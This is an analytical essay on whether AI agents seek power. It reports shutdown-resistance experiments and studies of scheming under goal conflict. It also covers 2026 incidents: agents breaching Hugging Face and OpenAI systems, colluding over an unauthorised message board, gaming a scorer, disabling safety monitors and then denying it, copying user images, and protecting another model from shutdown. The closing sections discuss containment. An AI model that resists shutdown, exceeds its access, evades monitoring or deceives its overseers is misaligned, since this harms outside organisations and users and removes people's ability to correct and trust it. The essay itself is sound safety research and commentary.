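A reader made a similar point in the online discussion of DeepMind's results. He thought the model recognised that avoiding shutdown would help with its task but gave more weight to an explicit instruction. Developers could fix this case with a sentence in the prompt, but he doubted that they could list every harmful step an agent might find useful. He also expected training on longer tasks to strengthen this kind of reasoning. One of the researchers replied that the results were consistent with "narrow"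 instrumental convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt its current task. He said the experiment gave no additional evidence for a different claim, that models acquire a general tendency towards self-preservation in training.

The shutdown experiment is evidence that a model can find an unauthorised way to achieve an assigned goal, and that a clear instruction can outweigh its reason to use that method. It is not yet known whether the instruction would still work in a different situation. In BlueDot, a researcher who spent a week replicating the tests suggested keeping the instructions clear and trying to bring back the resistance to shutdown by raising the stakes or making the shutdown look like a system fault.

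### Stories, roles and trained habits

Summerfield and his co-authors also criticized this kind of research more broadly, comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers reported remarkable successes, such as a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Summerfield and his co-authors saw the same weaknesses in research on AI scheming: anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and language that assumes models have beliefs and desires.

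One proposal is to replace the menacing story in a test with a harmless one that has the same structure. For example, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. Nobody would call the model dangerous for wavering between the two. A model that wavers between finishing maths problems and shutting down may be doing much the same thing.

They also looked at a study in which models played chess against a powerful program and sometimes altered the board instead of winning by legal moves. They accepted that o3 "often" cheated, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games, but DeepSeek R1 did so in 8 per cent. The study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but a simpler explanation is that the model played a bad move.

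Some later experiments changed the scenario to see whether the behaviour would disappear. Fortune (2026) reported that when a Google DeepMind team removed prompt language stressing the importance of the model's goal, scheming or sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. The team also observed that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts. This suggests that the earlier high rates came largely from instructions to put the goal first.

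The same article described an experiment that this explanation doesn't cover. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave models a chance to protect another AI model from shutdown. When Gemini 3 Flash had a history of positive interactions with the other model, it disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts had not stressed the importance of the models' tasks or goals.

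That rate is remarkably high, but the behavior isn't clearly a case of instrumental convergence, because rescuing a friendly colleague need not help a model finish its own work. Gemini may have learned from human writing how a loyal colleague behaves, or training may have given it some other preference. Either could be dangerous even if the model hasn't worked out that power would help it achieve its goals.

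Training can teach a model to argue for its own preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving. The training examples were single exchanges. In one, the model was asked whether it was alive, and it added to its answer that shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers then tested the models in 36 longer scenarios. Another model conducted up to eight turns of conversation, and a separate judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. The habit carried over into these conversations. In one that scored 8, the model argued clearly for its own preservation but did not refuse or deceive. A model that argues for its survival has therefore not necessarily worked out for itself why survival would be useful.

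Answers to questionnaires are harder still to interpret. A 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, cited in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), found that larger models expressed stronger preferences for preserving their goals, and that more training on human feedback increased their stated preference for avoiding shutdown. The 2026 paper tested a small model by having it choose between continuing and stopping. It cautions that choosing to continue doesn't show that the model has a motive or an intention to preserve itself.

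### Changing the incentives

If a model misbehaves for strategic reasons, changing what it stands to gain or lose should change how often it misbehaves. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute by running 23 models through 11 simulated settings, mostly office jobs, and collecting 628,653 samples. In one setting, the model selected messages for a chief executive and could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the model. In another, the model filtered spam and could misclassify a security alert about AI.

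The researchers varied 12 features of these settings independently. They called six strategic: whether the model had a stated goal, whether its aims conflicted with the humans' aims, whether it faced replacement or restriction, whether people would review its actions, whether misbehaving would achieve anything, and whether its reasoning was private. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour.

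The first versions of Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios usually produced no misbehaviour, so they had to revise them to get enough to study. Revising scenarios this way can bias an experiment. If a researcher rewords a scenario that threatens a model until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat, some of the fall in misbehaviour may have nothing to do with the threat, because the researcher chose wording that happened to produce a high rate alongside it. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this bias by testing each revision on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

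They measured effects in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Their statistical model was

odds of misbehaviour = exp(*b* + *c*₁(F₁) + … + *c*₁₂(F₁₂)),

where *b* sets a baseline, each F is the setting of one feature, and each *c* is that feature's estimated effect. Changing one feature multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. If the odds rise by a factor of 1.5, a rate of 2 per cent becomes about 3 per cent, and a rate of 50 per cent becomes 60 per cent.

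To estimate how strategic the behaviour was, they compared how well different sets of features explained it. Let A be the improvement in statistical fit from using only the strategic features, B the improvement from using only the others, and C the improvement from using all 12. The strategic share is

(A − B + C)/(2C).

If the improvements were 60, 50 and 100, for example, the share would be 55 per cent. The actual share was slightly over half, and it was between 30 and 70 per cent for most of the 17 models with enough data. The individual effects are more informative than the split, which depends on which features the researchers included.

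The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that models tended to misbehave more when they were given a goal and when that goal conflicted with human aims. Each of these changed the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. When either had a large effect in a particular model and setting, the effect was in the expected direction 92 per cent of the time. Threats had less consistent effects, and human review had even weaker effects.

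It also made little difference whether misbehaving would achieve anything. This counts against the view that the models were calculating how to achieve their goals, because an agent has no instrumental reason to take a step it knows won't help. Järviniemi and colleagues took it as some evidence that the models were responding more to prominent parts of the story than to consequences. They added that the text often discussed threats and conflicts for several paragraphs but gave subtler clues about whether an action would work, so the models may have missed those clues.

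More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, though individual models varied widely. The effect was especially large in recent Claude models. In one setting, an employee asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and these models often asked for clarification instead of sending it. The researchers counted this as unsanctioned behaviour, but a person who noticed a serious disagreement might reasonably have done the same. They found no clear trend in the overall importance of strategic features as models became more capable.

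The institute's blog post goes further than the paper, presenting the results as support for the view that earlier cases partly reflected "genuine misalignment". The paper avoids the term "misaligned behaviour" for what it measured and says it provides no direct evidence on the deeper questions about instrumental convergence and scheming. This caution seems right, since a goal conflict could affect a model's behaviour simply by making one option more noticeable.

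### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the institute published tests of a much more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Before the model's public release, the institute put it through a simulated security exercise with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target by corrupting software that others rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. These attacks were outside the scope of the exercise. Astra also created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

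The institute then tested whether unclear instructions were the cause by rewriting them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated targets on the internet, so the original wording can't explain every case.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A model indifferent to its limits would have had little reason to ask. But a rule requiring Astra to ask first provides little protection if it accepts such a reply as permission.

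OpenAI's own evaluations were more favourable, finding Astra better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in an OpenAI simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, and in one serious case it extracted a credential and used it to read private messages.

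The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can cause fewer problems across tens of thousands of tasks and still be more dangerous in an exercise that calls for hacking. Astra is also better at hacking, so some of the increase from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent may come from attacks that Sol would have attempted but failed to complete. Rates of completed attacks don't show how much of the increase is due to capability and how much to propensity.

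An exercise in attacking computers may also encourage a model to play the part of an attacker. The institute said the main limitation was that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The institute still thought similar behaviour was possible outside a simulation, partly because of earlier incidents. These included a cyber test with live internet access, in which the institute found unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

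### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, along with any resulting change in its behaviour. Some of the evidence for it is that models, when asked, can tell better than chance whether a transcript came from an evaluation. Summerfield and colleagues warned that recognising a test in a transcript doesn't prove that a model notices when it is being tested itself. Similarly, a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes can't necessarily detect whether its own computer is indoors.

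Models sometimes write during a test that they suspect it is one. In DeepMind's shutdown experiment, under the original instructions, 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs included Gemini writing that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. When the researchers told it in advance to comply, fewer runs were non-compliant, but Gemini raised this possibility in 89 per cent of those. It may have resisted shutdown because it treated the task as a puzzle. DeepMind did not report how often Gemini raised the possibility in runs where it complied, so we can't tell how much difference the suspicion made.

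A model that suspects it is being tested can behave better or worse than it would in real use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each suspect a test in 80 per cent of runs. The first behaves carefully when suspicious, misbehaving in 1 per cent of those runs and 20 per cent of the others, for an overall rate of 4.8 per cent. The second treats suspected tests as games, and its two rates are reversed, for an overall rate of 16.2 per cent. The first model looks safer in the test, but if neither suspected anything in real use, it would misbehave 20 times as often as the second.

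A model's written reasoning can help researchers tell these cases apart, but only if they can read it and any suspicion appears in it. Järviniemi and colleagues could analyse only some of their models this way. Suspicion appeared most often in the reasoning of the recent Claude models, and not always for the reasons the researchers expected. Long passages about threats or goal conflict changed the odds of suspicion appearing by at most a factor of two, and less conspicuous features, such as whether an action would work, had comparable effects. Making a scenario less dramatic may therefore not be enough to make it convincing.

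An agent with tools can also investigate its surroundings. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite initial countermeasures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on models reasoning about how someone will grade or reward them, which is another sign of awareness. OpenAI revised the document six days after publication to explain that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

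### Which predictions the evidence supports

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates the claim that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist it when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The experiments give good evidence for the first claim. Several models have taken unauthorised steps that helped with a task, and clarifying the instructions stopped this in some tests but not all. But tests built on maths exercises and invented offices do not show that a model would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goals.

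There is some evidence that models interfere with controls across different goals. They have done so while solving maths problems, playing chess and pursuing goals on behalf of an invented company. The effects of stated goals and goal conflict were also fairly consistent across the institute's settings. But researchers supplied most of those goals and often chose scenarios because they produced misbehaviour. Rates of interference also differ enormously between models with similar abilities, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any capable agent has a strong tendency to interfere, whatever its training.

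A lasting desire for power would be a different finding. To find evidence of it, researchers would have to see a model try to keep access or resources after its task had ended, or gather them across unrelated tasks without any instruction that favoured doing so. DeepMind's test of shutdown after the task comes closest to checking for this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied every time, but their task was only to solve a few maths problems, and all three are much older than GPT-6 Astra.

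## Were the 2026 breaches by AI agents cases of power-seeking?

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of companies and public bodies, so the evidence about power-seeking no longer comes only from invented scenarios. Nobody had told the agents to break in, and in several cases they gained access that their developers had tried to deny them. This looks like the power-seeking that people fear, but whether it supports Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument depends on why the agents acted and what they did with the access.

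### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a specific flaw in a target program. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

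*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another were using an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

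OpenAI described the damage in a technical report in August. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator access to a cluster of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also attacked OpenAI's research systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access.

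OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner what its agents were doing. Agents had been leaving each other messages on the same internal service since May. An alert on 27 June led staff to an improvised message board, but they decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over the service, and two days later, after making repairs, staff resumed cyber testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

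### Other incidents

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber test with live internet access showed that the problem could also arise in tests run outside AI companies.

Some agents went beyond their authorised access while doing ordinary research. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June while looking up public spending on medicines. The agent opened some private files, though the authorities said these contained no individual's personal data. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August. On 20 September, another agent got round network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot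 while trying to find out who wrote a blog post.

OpenAI's agents also misused the websites of US public bodies, including the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, which draws on BBC reporting, adds that in at least 53 cases an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and sent it elsewhere. Some of the agents' data transfers served no purpose in the task.

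On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two cases from its own coding work. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts to the security team on 3 October. In a case discovered three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor and then told the programmer that it hadn't. On 18 November, OpenAI described an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agent never ran the scripts or sent an email.

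These are only some of the known incidents. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reported that OpenAI had notified more than a hundred organisations and expected its review of the records to take months. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging at least 80 "cyber incidents". No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. The Decoder noted that METR had documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies.

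The published cases are also not a random sample, because developers have to notice an incident and decide to describe it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* is about agents that reportedly made over 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki. OpenAI had not disclosed the edits because it considered them similar to incidents it had already reported.

### Comparing the cases

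The table asks the same questions about each of the main incidents.

| Incident | Did the agents gain access beyond the task? | Was it a means to the task? | Did they try to keep it or avoid correction? | Would a faulty set-up or misread instruction explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Yes | Mostly | They tried to deceive automatic checks, but rarely people | Partly: many tasks were impossible |
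| OpenAI's own systems, June and July | Yes | In at least one attempt | They created accounts and regained lost access | Partly |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Partly: the evaluations were misconfigured |
| UK institute's live-internet test | Unclear, but they took unsanctioned action | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Australian portal, June | Yes | Yes | No sign of it | Unclear |
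| Outside chatbot, September | Yes | Yes | No sign of it | Partly: the network restrictions had a gap |
| Security alerts, 3 October | No | Doubtful | The agent weakened monitoring | Probably |
| Removed monitor, 6 October | No | Yes, as the agent read the task | The agent removed monitoring and denied it | Not the denial |
| Email scripts, November | No | No apparent connection | The scripts were for secret copying, but never ran | Possibly a side effect of training |

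The agents were pursuing an assigned task in the clearest cases of unauthorised access, and they gained no new access in the cases that look most like evasion of human control. The incidents at OpenAI in June and July come closest to combining unauthorised access with evasion, since agents gained administrator access, created an account that preserved it, and later regained it after the company cut them off.

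A faulty set-up often explains how an agent could do something but not why it did it. The gap in the network restrictions let the September agent reach the chatbot, but the agent still had to look for a way out. The ExploitGym instructions made clear that agents should use only the intended flaw. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

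### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions so they could cheat on the test. METR came to the slightly different conclusion that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also examine their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer and hoped that private data at Hugging Face would help. OpenAI had never set up this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

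METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. An agent could have more than one motive:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted a solution or records of other attempts.
- 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials.
- 21 wanted to help other agents or strengthen the group.

Understanding or reaching the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. It had also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, but OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to get a passing score. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee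 who helped write the company's account of the attack, had a similar impression, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

The 66 agents with a broader interest are the most relevant to instrumental convergence. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. Unlike an agent that needs one specific file, an agent that doesn't know what it needs has a good reason to want general-purpose access to as many places as it can get into.

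The agents' circumstances also gave them little reason to comply. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An agent that can't pass legitimately and cares only about passing gains almost nothing by complying, so even a small chance of success makes cheating worthwhile.

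This pattern fits the idea that the agents were responding to incentives, but it could also have arisen because agents with impossible tasks kept working for longer and so had more time to come across the board. OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed the agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the general point that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving agents with solvable and unsolvable tasks the same amount of time and showing both groups the board.

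### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Some of the agents' behaviour fits the classic argument less well. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances or end their runs, because the results would help the others. One with a very large budget left hesitated to give it up, but other agents persuaded it. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

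An agent whose only goal was to pass its own test would have little to lose in that position, but also nothing to gain by helping. These agents seem to have aimed for the group's success as well. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they kept doing so where the tool was not available. The behaviour may owe as much to learned loyalty as to calculation, as may Gemini's protection of another model in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiment.

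It also shows that self-preservation was not an overriding goal for these agents, since they treated their own continued operation as something they could give up in pursuit of other goals. This behavior is consistent with instrumental convergence, but it would be surprising from models that had a strong, separate desire to survive.

A group can seek resources effectively even when its members are willing to sacrifice themselves. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined the attack. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but agents rarely held back for such reasons. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

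### The agents that disabled monitoring

The October cases raise a different worry, because disabling a monitor can reduce human control even if it gives the agent no new access.

The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) gives the agents' apparent reasons. The first had been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat system, and later treated this as a reason to switch off the security alerts. The second was moving a program and removed the monitor so that the result would match a reference version. Both considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

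OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but it also began developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off and said, "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior." ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reported that the two incidents affected nobody outside the company.

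In the first case, the agent probably misread an instruction. The second is harder to explain, because misunderstanding the task doesn't account for the false denial. The agent may have been hiding what it did, but models also make false statements when they have no monitor to evade. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes a model that failed to find earnings figures for a California county, invented some and attributed them to the source it had been asked to use.

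Researchers could test whether agents specifically avoid monitoring by giving them the same coding job with different components to preserve. An agent that drops a monitor and a harmless logging tool equally often is probably careless about anything that doesn't match the reference version. If it drops only the monitor, and does so more often when it is about to break a rule, that would be much stronger evidence of evasion.

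In July, OpenAI discovered that several instances of a model in the GPT-5.6 series had inserted instructions into their own summaries during training to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the user. At Hugging Face, by contrast, METR found that agents often reasoned about deceiving automated checks but very rarely about deceiving humans. Neither finding establishes that the models had a general aim of escaping human control, since a model can hide a mistake just to get a better score.

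Another case in OpenAI's September disclosures sounds more like a bid for independence. It involved the removal of an "obligation to be subservient", a phrase quoted in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). This would be a serious warning sign if the agent then refused correction, but the phrase alone doesn't show that the agent gained or kept any power.

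The email scripts fit the power-seeking argument least well. Copying someone's messages could give an agent useful information, but the scripts had no apparent connection to the agent's work. OpenAI thought they might be a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection (text that outsiders plant to take over an agent), but was uncertain.

### Was this loss of control?

Stuart Russell has called the incidents "significant loss of control events". In November, he said the agents had broken into Hugging Face and then come back and taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

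In September, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report on AI risks to the General Assembly. Hindustan Times paraphrases its definition of loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition applies regardless of the system's goals, so a program that copies itself from computer to computer could cause a loss of control without having any. Conversely, if an agent tried to seize power and its developer stopped it at once, that would be power-seeking without a loss of control.

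By this definition, Russell is right about July. OpenAI's barriers did not constrain the agents, and for days its staff did not know that the agents needed to be stopped. The loss was temporary and limited to certain systems. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym evaluations, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the model family mainly responsible. Its account of the response describes no attempt by the agents to prevent this.

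Russell's description of agents that "came back" is less accurate. OpenAI says that the attacks on its own infrastructure did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach, and the agents that regained administrator access on 19 July ran on a different model in a separate evaluation. It also says that customer data and products were unaffected. Russell's wording suggests that a single group was extending its territory, but later agents got at least some of their access from what earlier ones had left behind.

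The September incident shows how people can fail to stop an agent that isn't resisting. Monitoring detected the contact with the chatbot after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued until about two and a half hours after the contact. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two other cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Slow detection makes a loss of control more likely whether an agent seeks power or has only misunderstood its job.

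### A narrow task or a lasting desire

Suppose Russell's coffee robot finds the kitchen locked and steals a key. It has gained power without permission, as a means to its goal. But if its only goal is to fetch that one cup of coffee, it has no reason to keep the key afterwards. A key would also be useful to robots with other errands, which is all that instrumental convergence requires.

The 2026 incidents fit this pattern well. Different agents were trying to complete a spreadsheet, find a protein database, look up medicine spending, identify a blogger and pass a hacking test. All of them tried to reach information or systems beyond what their developers or the owners had authorised. This is some of the best evidence so far that real agents with different goals turn to similar means, and nobody had designed most of these situations to produce that behaviour.

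It doesn't show that each agent worked this out for itself. Many of the agents came from the same developer, whose training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to set a post to a particular time but had no authorised way to do so. It took control of its environment to change the time and was rewarded. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing became more common over part of the training that contributed to the research model. A habit learned in training could therefore explain some of the similarity between the agents.

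Such a habit could eventually become a desire for access as an end in itself, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini feared of agents that confuse means with ends. The unnecessary transfers of users' images show that agents sometimes do unauthorised things that don't help with their tasks. But moving an image gives an agent little power, and the agents on the message board mostly discussed tasks that no model had solved. If agents had wanted access for its own sake, agents with solvable tasks would have had as much reason to seek it.

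After Hugging Face revoked the credentials on 13 July, one of the remaining agents considered getting a new one but decided to wait, and another simply told the message board that its credential no longer worked. But some agents passed their research to others before their runs ended, and some left programs running to report on the scorer afterwards. These steps were meant to make the results outlast the agents' runs, though still for the purpose of passing the evaluation.

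METR did not investigate how this behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A lasting desire for power therefore remains possible, but the incidents don't require one to explain them. Access can also last without an agent wanting it to. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July used keys that earlier activity had left in storage, and those keys would have worked whether or not anyone had meant to keep them.

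## What can containment achieve?

The main attraction of containment is that a developer can delete a key or disconnect a computer without knowing an agent's goals. If OpenAI's staff had deleted the leftover keys before 19 July, agents could not have used them to get back into the company's systems for any purpose.

A barrier that contains a power-seeking agent also stops one that is confused or that an outsider has hijacked. The power-seeking argument gives developers a further reason to build the barrier well, because an agent with a reason to get out will look for gaps and needs only one, while an ordinary faulty program gets through a gap only by chance.

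### From oracles to sandboxes

Early proposals concerned a machine that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) calls this an Oracle AI and analyses several ways of controlling it. This is a severe form of containment because only answers leave the box, but the paper still identifies considerable challenges. The answers affect the world because people act on them, and a sufficiently skilled system might persuade its operators to give it more control.

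Bostrom's *Superintelligence* divided containment, or "boxing", into physical and informational kinds. Physical containment stops a system from affecting the world except through approved channels, and informational containment restricts what those channels can carry. He thought even an oracle would have an instrumental reason to escape, because it could then acquire more computing capacity and influence which questions people asked it. To catch dishonest answers, he suggested building several slightly different oracles and comparing their answers, which works only if they don't all have reason to tell the same lie.

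*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) gives containment two purposes: to prevent a system from tampering with its environment without authorisation, and to keep people's observations of it accurate during testing. If a system can alter the records of a test, the results can't be trusted, even if the system never leaves the box. The OpenAI agent that removed its own monitor in October 2026 gained no new access, but it defeated the second purpose.

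Babcock and colleagues also thought earlier proposals were too burdensome for any project with competitors, and asked whether lighter measures would still reduce the risk. They wanted researchers to start work on containment well before any system was dangerous, so that developers could fit the barriers into their ordinary infrastructure and test them without having to get everything right the first time. OpenAI did much of this work in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, with its largest training run on hold, which is roughly the situation Babcock and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

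*Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of containment proposals, argued that the vocabulary was still too loose for practical application. Yampolskiy himself had become pessimistic by *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which cites a general consensus among researchers that nobody can maintain confinement successfully. It also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who said that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". It would be pointless because nobody can benefit from a machine that lets no information out.

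### What developers contain today

Developers now limit several things separately, and each limit blocks a different route to power:

- *Network access* determines which other computers an agent can reach.
- *Permissions* determine which files it can read or change and which programs it can run.
- *Credentials*, such as passwords and keys, let it act with someone else's authority.
- *Computing capacity* limits how much work it can do and how many copies of itself it can run.
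- *Model weights* are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model elsewhere, so developers try to keep them out of the reach of agents as well as thieves.
- *Duration* limits how long a run lasts, and so how long a plan the agent can carry out.

How tight these limits are depends on the stage of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a research stage, followed by internal and then external deployment. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes, environments that restrict a model's privileges. Virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computer, and outer barriers cut the cluster off from the internet. In internal deployment, employees use the models for practical work and can give them access to the wider internet and the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI relies most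 on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave, and more on the model's alignment as access widens.

That order makes sense if motives are hard to verify at first and evidence about them builds up. It also means many of the barriers are gone by the time employees start using a model, so misjudging its motives matters much more from then on.

During evaluations of dangerous abilities, the barrier has to contain a model that has its usual safeguards switched off and is trying its hardest to break into systems because the testers told it to.

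### The price of isolation

Suppose a company asks an agent to update its billing program for a new sales tax. The company can choose how much access to give it:

| Access | Work the agent can do | Harm the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the code to read | Suggest changes for a programmer to test | Suggest a harmful change that the programmer overlooks |
| A sealed computer for running the copy | Test its changes and correct its mistakes | Damage the test computer |
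| The same computer, with internet access | Look up the tax rules and download missing components | Send the code to outsiders or attack other companies |
| Credentials for the live billing system | Install the update and correct customers' bills | Misdirect payments or lock out the staff |

Each row adds to both columns. An agent that can correct customers' bills can also falsify them, and no permission setting allows one while preventing the other.

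The company can improve this trade-off somewhat. An employee could download the tax rules in advance and leave a copy on the sealed computer. This would give the agent most of the benefit of the internet with little of the danger, but only if the employee guessed correctly what it would need. An employee could also install the finished update, so the agent would never hold the credentials. Both arrangements require human labour that the agent was meant to save. They also leave the harm in the first row, the old oracle problem, because the employee still has to decide whether to trust code that the agent wrote.

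OpenAI has faced the same trade-off. IT Brief UK reported that when the company resumed limited internal use of a model that had gone beyond its instructions, it began with intentionally conservative controls and later tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing capacity as the monitored models. According to an account of a December post by OpenAI, the company also described its 2026 pause as a competitive disadvantage that it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Babcock and colleagues had worried about this kind of pressure ten years earlier.

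### Is perfect containment computable?

Some computer scientists think they can prove that containment must fail. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used an argument from the theory of computation, and published a journal version in 2021. They imagined a procedure, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R and any input D and always says correctly whether running R on D would harm humans. The proof that no such procedure exists builds on a result of Alan Turing's from 1936:

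1. Turing showed that no procedure can say correctly, for every program T and every input I, whether T will eventually stop when someone runs it on I. This is the halting problem.
2. Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that Harm exists.
3. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in a way that harms nobody. If T stops, the new program goes on to do something harmful.
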